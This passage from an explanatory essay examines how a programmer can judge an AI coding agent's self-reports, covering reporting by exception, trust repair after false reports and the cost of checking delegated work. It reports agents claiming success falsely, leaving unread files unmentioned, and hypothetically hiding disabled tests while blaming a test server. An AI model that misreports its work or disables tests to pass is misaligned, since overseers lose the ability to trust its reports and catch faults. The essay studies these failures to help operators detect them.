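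The classifier may be less useful outside these tasks. All the false reports came from tasks built to fail, while many of the truthful ones came from tasks built to succeed, so it may have partly learned to recognise failing tasks. The researchers also left out the opposite error, in which an agent finishes a job but doesn't claim to have done so. The correction might therefore make agents less likely to report work they have finished, which would encourage disuse. If the programmer's vendor keeps the model's internal states private, she would also need the vendor to run the method for her.

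### When silence means that all is well

Some operators ask to hear only about problems. This reporting by exception saves attention, but silence can mean either that the work went well or that the agent missed a fault, crashed or failed to send its message.

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 jobs and crashes silently in 50. Of the other 950, it completes 855 correctly and fails on 95, but reports only 76 of those failures. The programmer hears nothing about 924 jobs, of which 92.5% are correct. If the harness also sends a message whenever a job ends, she can identify the 50 crashes at once. Of the 874 jobs that end without a reported problem, 97.8% are correct. Deep Space 1 had a separate tone for good health for the same reason.

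The end-of-job message doesn't reveal the 19 failures that the agent didn't report. Agents that left files unread in OverclaimBench usually didn't mention it, so a message that lists no problems can be weak evidence that there were none. A safer approach is to define some exceptions in advance and have software detect them, such as a fall in the number of tests or a change to a file outside the refund system. Support for these precautions comes from design reasoning and arithmetic rather than experiments with operators.

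### Repairing trust after a false report

When the programmer discovers a false report, she has good reason to trust the agent's next reports less. Restoring her trust improves calibration only if the reporting has improved or she has overreacted, but studies of trust repair mostly measure whether trust rises again.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people rated their trust in a construction robot at 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully. The published figures imply that trust fell to about 57 after a failure. After the robot apologised with a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss, and in a second task it recovered 38%. The apology gave people no evidence that the robot would do better next time.

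An explanation can repair trust whether or not it is true. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for repairing trust with apologies, denials, promises and explanations. In one experiment it cites, blaming outside factors repaired trust best, and attributing the failure to a lack of integrity repaired it least. An agent that blames an unreliable test server might therefore regain more trust than one that admits it hid three disabled tests, regardless of which account is true. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that users broadly prefer chatbot apologies that explain the error, but this preference doesn't show that the explanations are accurate.

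According to research reviewed in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as failures accumulate, and a broken promise damages trust more than simpler attempts at repair do. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites evidence that no purely verbal strategy fully restores perceived trustworthiness after repeated violations, but that a system that shows it has improved can become more trusted than it was at first.

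Demonstrated performance is also better for calibration than an apology, because it is evidence about future reports. If the vendor has changed how the agent reports, the programmer can draw a new random sample, and 30 clean checks would again give an upper bound of 9.5%. If nothing has changed, the false report stays in her count, and one false report in a sample of 30 gives an upper bound of 14.9%, with or without an apology.

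### What checking costs

The best checks can take up the time that the operator hoped to save. Wang and Wang call this a "feedback paradox". Looking only at pictures saved effort but never produced a successful scene, and finding the cause of the failures required the kind of inspection their arrangement was supposed to make unnecessary.

A rough calculation shows how much checking an operator can afford. Let *h* be the time she would need to do the job herself, *b* the time to brief the agent, *k* the time to check its work and *p* its chance of success. If her check catches every failure and she redoes failed jobs herself, delegating takes *b* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*h* on average. This is less than *h* only when:

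*b* + *k* < *ph*

Suppose the agent succeeds 70% of the time and needs a 15-minute briefing. On a job that would take the programmer four hours, she can expect to save time if she spends less than 153 minutes checking. On a 20-minute job, the briefing alone takes longer than the time she can expect to save.

She can reduce *k* by using an automatic checker or checking only some jobs, but some faults will then get through, and dealing with them takes time too. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with a false or unsupported claim took 4.3 further messages from the user on average, and that figure covers only claims that somebody caught. The calculation also assumes that she could do the job herself. If the agent works in a programming language she doesn't know, *h* may be very large, but she will probably find the work hard to check as well. If she can judge the refund code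 only by working out the whole repair again, she might as well have written it herself.
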